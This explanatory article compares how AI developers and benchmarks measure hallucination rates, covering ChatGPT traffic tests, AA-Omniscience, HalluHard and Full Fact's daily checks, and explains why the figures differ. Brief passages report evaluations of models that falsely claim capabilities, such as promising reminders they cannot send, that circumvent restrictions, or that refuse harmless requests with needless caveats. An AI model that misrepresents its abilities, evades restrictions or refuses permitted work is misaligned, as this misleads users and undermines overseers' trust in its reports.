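As with claim precision, a model can do better here by saying less or declining. gpt-5-main, which replaced GPT-4o as the ordinary chat model, made fewer mistakes partly by claiming less. It gave 0.9 fewer correct claims per answer and about 0.4 fewer wrong ones, so true claims made up roughly 70% of the net reduction. On these counts, its answers are better only if a false claim does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a true one does good.

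The reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, doesn't show that trade-off when compared with GPT-4o. It made more correct claims and about a third as many wrong ones. Compared with o3, the reasoning model it replaced, it made 0.5 fewer correct claims and 0.8 fewer wrong claims per answer.

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated twice as often as the older o1. On this traffic, o3's share of wrong claims was about the same as GPT-4o's, possibly because o3 could look facts up. But of the four models, o3 made the most claims and had the highest share of answers with a major error.

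### Prompts that earlier models got wrong

Ordinary requests become a less sensitive test as errors get rarer, because the grader's own mistakes make up more of the measured error rate. According to AIgazine, OpenAI graded GPT-5.2 with an AI model that had web access, on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real conversations. If such a grader caught every false claim but also rejected 2% of the true ones, it would measure a tenfold drop in false claims, from 10% to 1%, as a roughly fourfold drop, from 11.8% to 3.0%.

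Developers can collect more errors to count by testing on prompts where models tend to fail. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it reported fewer hallucinated claims than with GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. It also reported fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to AI Tools Verified (2026). Users can't work out from a relative reduction on selected prompts how often to expect an error, because halving a rate could mean going from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

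OpenAI again tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. It measured how often a new answer contained any factual error and how often it repeated the error that the user had reported. Astra did substantially better on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gains were largest at the fastest settings with the least reasoning, which suggests that they didn't come only from longer reasoning.

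OpenAI warns that the rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use. For example, suppose a model fails 80% of the time on 50 hard requests and 5% of the time on 950 easy ones. It makes about 88 errors in 1,000 requests, a rate of 9%. If users flag every error and the developer reruns the model on those 88 prompts, it will make about 34 errors, a rate of 39%.

The same example shows why a new model can't be compared with the original flagged answers. All of those answers were wrong, so even the unchanged model appears to improve, from 100% to 39%. Comparing two models on the same prompts is fairer, but if many of the flagged answers came from Sol or a close relative, the prompts would still be unusually hard for Sol. The second measure could favour a new model even more, because the new model would pass if it made a different mistake.

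### What Astra's 4.2% measures

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) presented these scores as the models' hallucination rates, but they probably measure something much narrower.

The numbers appear among the alignment results, next to tests of whether the model circumvents restrictions. In the same announcement, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of a model's misleading claims about its own capabilities, and says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities and affordances. The numbers very likely come from this evaluation, since 12.2% is 2.9 times 4.2%.

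An assistant fails such a test if, for example, it promises to send a reminder tomorrow when it has no tool to do so. These false promises can cause real trouble, but they are closer to closed-domain errors, because the model has a description of its tools. The 4.2% is therefore weak evidence of how often Astra gets history or medicine wrong.

### AA-Omniscience

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% on a different test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test covers over 40 topics. For the first version, the company had a language model generate 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, in domains such as law, health and software engineering.

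The models answer from memory, without web search. Artificial Analysis argues that memory matters even when a model can search, because choosing the right search terms depends on it. In its example, a model that expands "MCP" as "Multi Client Persistence" rather than Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, will search for the wrong thing.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports two main measures besides accuracy. If $c$ is the share of all questions answered correctly and $w$ the share answered wrongly, they are

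$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{1-c}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\,(c - w)$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partly. A model that gets 79 questions out of 100 right and 12 wrong has a hallucination rate of 12/21, or 57%.

Those are approximately the results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis gives its accuracy as 79% and its net score as 67, which implies about 12% wrong answers. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, from 64 to 67, at different settings, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score can't be above 64, which caps its accuracy at about 65%.

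| | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum reasoning | Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | At most about 65% |
| Wrong | About 12% | At most about 4% |
| Hallucination rate | About 57% | 4% |
| Net score | 67 | At most 64 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but Gemini is more likely to decline a question than answer it wrongly. If Gemini's accuracy is at the cap, it gives wrong answers to about 1.4% of all questions. It would then be the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times the benefit of a right one. If its accuracy is lower, that threshold would be higher.

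The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but out of only 20 questions it didn't get right, so its rate rises to 50%.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, which judging by its name has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. That rate means it declined or only partly answered 92% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and there were presumably a great many of those.

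Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting, down from 92% for Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The share of all questions answered wrongly must therefore have fallen by at least about 45%, whatever the two models' exact accuracies. If the model had only declined to answer more often, accuracy would have stayed flat or fallen.

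Astra's 51% isn't strictly comparable with Gemini's 4%, because Artificial Analysis tested Astra before introducing version 1.1 of the benchmark in October. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores.

Even so, scores have improved quickly since the test launched in November 2025, when all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Training on leaked questions doesn't seem to explain the newer scores. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points and correlated at 0.991.

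Unlike a reader, the test does not take into account how confidently an answer is expressed, so a wrong answer introduced with "I think, but I'm not sure" can count the same as one stated flatly. Caution earns credit only if the model withholds the answer. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, raters marked cautious answers down.

Developers also use outside tests in their system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview included AA-Omniscience and three other factual tests, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. One, 100Q-Hard, counts "unsure" answers separately from correct ones. Another used ECLeKTic, a Google dataset based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. Testing a model on it in 12 languages can show whether the model knows a fact in one language but invents an answer in another.

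### HalluHard

Short questions leave out much of what people ask assistants to do, such as explaining a court ruling and then answering follow-up questions about it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations, each opening with one of 950 questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines or programming. A language model played the user and wrote two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three answers.

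The models were instructed to cite a source for every factual claim. Outside programming, a judge based on GPT-5-mini extracted the claims, searched for the cited sources and read their full text, including PDFs. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source didn't exist as cited or didn't support the claim. For example, one model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark includes time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

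For programming, the judge looked for invented packages, imports and functions, and counted the whole answer as hallucinated if it found even one. The table gives the share of answers that were hallucinated for programming, and the share of claims for everything else.

| | Average | Programming | Medical | Research | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% |
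| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 52.8% |

All of these models have since been replaced, so the figures are a record of early 2026.

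Web search fixed most of the faulty references. On the research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. But the source still didn't support 51.6% of the model's claims, compared with 73.8% without search. For Claude Opus 4.5, that share fell further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues think the choice of sources explains the difference between the models. Claude cited more encyclopedias, whereas GPT more often found research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models couldn't open from a link.

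In the three domains with citations, error rates rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later, probably because the model was relying on its own earlier text. In programming, error rates fell over the conversation. Those conversations tended to start with "build X" and end with a small fix, which gave the model fewer chances to make things up.

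The judge is fairly accurate, but it has only been tested on a small sample. Two postgraduate students checked just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge matched their consensus on whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time, and the students matched each other 92.5% of the time. An error rate of about one claim in eight matters little when the measured rate is 75%, but it would make a measured rate of 5% meaningless.

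Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to test when models decline to answer. The models declined more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. The researchers suspect that partial knowledge of a real item makes a model more likely to guess, since the guess has some chance of being right. If so, a test built on made-up names will overstate how cautious an assistant is about real but obscure ones.

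### Four error rates for one generation of models

GPT-5 generation models can score very differently on these tests. Fan and colleagues report their own results and also cite scores on SimpleQA and on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics.

| Test | Model | Web search | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | GPT-5 family, best case | Off | About 1% of claims |
| ChatGPT traffic | gpt-5-thinking | On | 4.5% of claims |
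| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking | On | At most 4.9% of questions |
| HalluHard | gpt-5-thinking | Off | 64.8% on average |

Missing search can't explain all of the gap in hallucination rates between ChatGPT traffic and HalluHard, because GPT-5.2-thinking still hallucinated at a rate of 38.2% on HalluHard with search. HalluHard's questions are also harder, and Fan and colleagues deliberately chose niche material. For example, half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations.

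HalluHard also applies a stricter standard, counting a true claim with the wrong source as a hallucination. That standard suits a lawyer who has to cite the source in court. Someone who only wants to know whether the claim is true might prefer the ChatGPT measure.

A user's error rate depends on the questions they ask, and it may be far from any of these rates. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* comes closer to everyday use, at least for people in Britain. The fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff assessed the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation on sensitive topics such as asylum support.

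The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also gave a rule that applies in only one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A claim-by-claim grader could easily miss the second mistake because it might find a web page that supports the rule. Asking the same questions repeatedly also showed that some answers changed from day to day, which a single run can't detect.

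### Helpfulness and tone in the same releases

Published tests measure both hallucination and usefulness for the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. HealthBench Professional grades answers to clinicians' questions, and its scores below include OpenAI's adjustment for length. GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' tests of professional work, use Elo ratings, in which points reflect the chance of winning a comparison.

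| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 92% | 51% |
| Internal hallucination benchmark | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | – | About 45 Elo points lower |
| AA-Briefcase | – | About 90 Elo points higher |

On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 45 points below another should win about 44% of their comparisons, and one rated 90 points above should win about 63%. Judges' preferences therefore moved modestly and in both directions, while Astra's wrong answers on AA-Omniscience fell by nearly half or more. In *FLAME*'s standard training, by contrast, the win rate rose and accuracy fell.

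The GDPval-AA result may have little to do with honesty. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have done less work. On AA-Briefcase, Astra's analysis improved, but judges liked its presentation less than Sol's. An assistant can apparently become more accurate while its work looks less polished, and a single preference score would combine accuracy and polish.

OpenAI also reported an improvement in tone. In its tests, Astra was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive or judgmental caveats. The reward-model experiments showed that fewer caveats can mean more false confidence, but Astra's AA-Omniscience results show no sign of that.

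Answer length can also distort comparisons of helpfulness. OpenAI notes that long answers have more chances to earn points on HealthBench, so on HealthBench Professional it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's higher score didn't come from writing more, since its answers averaged 3,185 characters and Sol's averaged 3,228.

Some newer tests score usefulness and accuracy together. In the current version of Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks, judges check each piece of work against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A developer who trained against such a score couldn't offset an invented precedent with a well-organised memo.

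### What else changed between releases

None of these comparisons isolates preference tuning, because new releases can also differ in pretraining data, size, reasoning, use of search and verifiable-reward training.

HalluHard shows roughly how much two of those factors, web search and reasoning, can matter. Turning on web search cut Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% without any new training. By comparison, GPT-5.2's rate was 13 points lower than GPT-5's when both ran without reasoning or search. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, although the medium setting did worse than the low one. Opus 4.5's rate barely changed between its reasoning settings.

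OpenAI's test on ChatGPT traffic avoids part of this problem because all four models could browse. But a model that had learned to search more often, or to read the results more carefully, would still have made fewer errors. The drop from 12.9% to 4.5% also includes the effect of switching from a model that answers directly to one that reasons first. Preference tuning could even have raised the error rate over this period, if search and reasoning lowered it by more.
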